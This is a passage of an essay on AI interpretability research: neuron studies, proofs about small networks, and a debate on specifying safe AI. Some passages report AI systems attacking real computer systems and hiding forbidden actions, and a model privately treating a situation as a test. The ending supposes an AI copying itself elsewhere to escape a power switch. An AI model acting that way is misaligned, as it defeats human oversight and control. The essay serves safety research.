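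If networks work this way, examining neurons one at a time is not much use. Researchers have instead trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model. The second model only approximates the first, so anything it leaves out stays unexplained.

### Do most neurons have one job?

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that he and others misread it. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it detected a V shape that both share. He attributes most of the apparent disorder in the network's last layers to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak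 tools. After architectural improvements that left model size and training data unchanged, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the open language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated functions because, during training, they come to detect things related to what they already detect. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

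The 90% comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one researcher might count as one job and another as three. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. Even if the figure is right, a network with a million neurons has two million halves, and the 2% to 4% that nobody understands would be 40,000 to 80,000 of them.

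Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure conflicts less with Cammarata's than it appears to, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

### What the neurons do together

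*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its activation, to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated questions, about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases what it added stood for "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron seems to have two jobs if judged by its inputs, but its output shows that it does the same thing in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

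They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An engineer can take a bearing out of a gearbox and test it, but may not be able to isolate a fact in a single neuron and test it there, even when it's clear what each neuron represents.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%.

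*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The number is still large, and it grows with the size of the model.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
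| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, which would take a person 79 hours to read at one second per neuron. Software could read them, but somebody would still have to find out how their contributions interact. Simon's insulated rooms were easy to study separately because they hardly affected one another, and nobody has shown that neurons have so little effect on each other.

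Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour. A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is good evidence that the descriptions are meaningful, but the judge would be poor at detecting rare activations. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case.

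The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions hold somewhat beyond the data they were based on. But this also shows that even a very large sample of text does not cover a neuron's full range. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for studying networks' mechanisms was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary text contains few such situations.

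### Why Anthropic's team changed its aims

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and other needs had become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

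One tool that Anthropic uses instead translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test but its output did not mention this, which is information that developers who rely on replayed conversations need.

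The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers and does not directly reward true descriptions, so investigators have to confirm what they find by other means. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They can warn of trouble that nobody predicted, but an engineer cannot use them to calculate what a model will do in conditions it has never encountered.

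Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others want to continue, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how parts of networks work, and that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really happening.

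### From an explanation to a guarantee

Even if researchers understood every part, they would still have to turn their explanation into a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues attempted this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64.

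Explaining how a network works can shorten a proof about it. These networks give most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof that larger numbers always get enough extra weight, and that copying works for every number, does not have to check every combination. The provers for collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, search through cases without using an explanation of what the neurons do. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

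They also met an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. The explanation describes the main pattern in the network's parameters but not the small deviations from it, which have no apparent structure. A proof can either compute their exact effect, which makes it long again, or assume that they all combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and 100 unexplained deviations each raise or lower that lead by 0.05. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift is typically about 0.5, and it cancels the lead only about 4 times in 100,000. In the worst case, every deviation lowers the lead, the total shift is 5, and the answer is wrong. Engineers can likewise add the tolerances in a gearbox statistically or by worst case, but a factory can randomise its parts to make their errors independent. Training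 adjusts all of a network's parameters together, so a proof cannot assume the deviations are independent.

Depth makes this worse. Suppose that each of 60 layers adds an unexplained error of 0.001 and can enlarge the error it receives by 10%. The largest possible error at the end is

0.001 × (1.1⁶⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 3.0

Without the enlargement it would be 0.06. Real errors might mostly cancel, but the proof must cover the case where they don't.

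A later paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, obtained useful bounds for another kind of small network, which combines two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation of how the networks work guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every input. However, there are only 14,400 inputs, and the guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks.

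The unexplained part of a language model is much larger. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the strong activations of one neuron at a time with a simulation based on the neuron's description, the simulation repaired only 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The 2.9% rise in loss after they removed the weak activations is also an average, so it doesn't show how large the rise was on the worst-affected tokens. If the loss was 2 units per token before the removal, the average rise was 0.058. That could come from a tiny change on every token, or from no change on 99% of tokens and a rise of 5.8 on the rest, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely there. A safety guarantee would have to rule out such large rises wherever they mattered.

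These proofs also had an exact specification, since everybody agrees which of four numbers is the largest. Nobody has a comparable definition of good behaviour for a general AI system.

### Specifying an AI that starts companies

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised people worried about catastrophic AI for neglecting high-reliability engineering and suggested they try writing detailed specifications, perhaps 300 pages long. Developers already do something similar for chatbots when they write down how a model should respond to a request for medical advice or a question about whether it is conscious. One commenter on the dispute noted that much of the safety work on current systems consists of extending such documents.

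Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by drawing on his work as a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that would fly through the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each subsystem had to do, such as output a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise within a stated limit. Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist yet. An AI that could invent such things would be valuable because nobody could tell it in advance what to do.

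One answer to Byrnes's objection is to specify only what the AI must not do. Another commenter pointed out that the law is already a fairly detailed list of prohibitions, and a third recommended Leveson's method, which starts from the losses to prevent. Prohibitions answer part of the objection, because a ban on fraud can be written without knowing what the company will sell. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to show that an AI will obey "don't break the law" in situations it has never encountered, and a longer document would not help.

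Byrnes still supports high-reliability engineering. The builders of the solar sensor could test it against heat and radiation, but not in the corona, where it had to work the first time. They relied on a deep understanding of the device, and checked that understanding against many different tests to expose anything they had missed. Byrnes thinks advanced AI will need the same approach, because no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AI systems invent technologies and have opportunities to take power. He expects the specification to concern an AI's motives rather than its individual actions, but says he doesn't know how to write it.

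Byrnes disagrees with people who expect gradual progress to remove the problem because developers can correct each model before building the next. He argues that the last safe test will still differ greatly from the first situation in which a failure is irreversible. The forecasts from replayed conversations partly support him, because the forecasters do not claim that their predictions would stay accurate after a large change in what models can do.

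### Reliable narrow parts and spare copies

A commenter who disagreed with Byrnes wanted to start with smaller goals, such as making a single reply from a language model succeed 99.99% of the time on a particular kind of task. The commenter acknowledged that this would not solve every problem, but argued that vehicle engineering does not solve every traffic problem either. Byrnes compared such a model to a car that works on a warm, dry indoor track but might fail at once in cold rain, which he called reliable but not robust. He also noted that nobody had built a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

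The answer depends on whether the rest of the system can constrain what a part does. In the invoice program, ordinary code limits the effects of a misreading, so the firm gains from every improvement in the reader. An agent that chooses its own tasks has no such limits. A commenter with experience of large computer systems added that improving reliability beyond about 99.9% becomes very expensive and also sacrifices features and speed, and expected cautious developers to lose to competitors.

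Another commenter suggested using many AI systems to check one another. If 99.9% of them behave well, the task resembles building reliable institutions out of unreliable people. As with voting among programs, this helps only if the copies do not share faults. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that training has given every copy the same hidden fault, a thousand copies are no safer than one. The commenter also considered copies that each behave well 99.9% of the time. The danger in that case is an unusual situation that affects them all at once.

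The simplest proposal in the discussion was a switch, isolated from all networks, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can specify such a switch completely and test it as often as they like, whatever the AI is doing. But the switch helps only if somebody knows when to press it and the AI has not already copied itself to another data centre.
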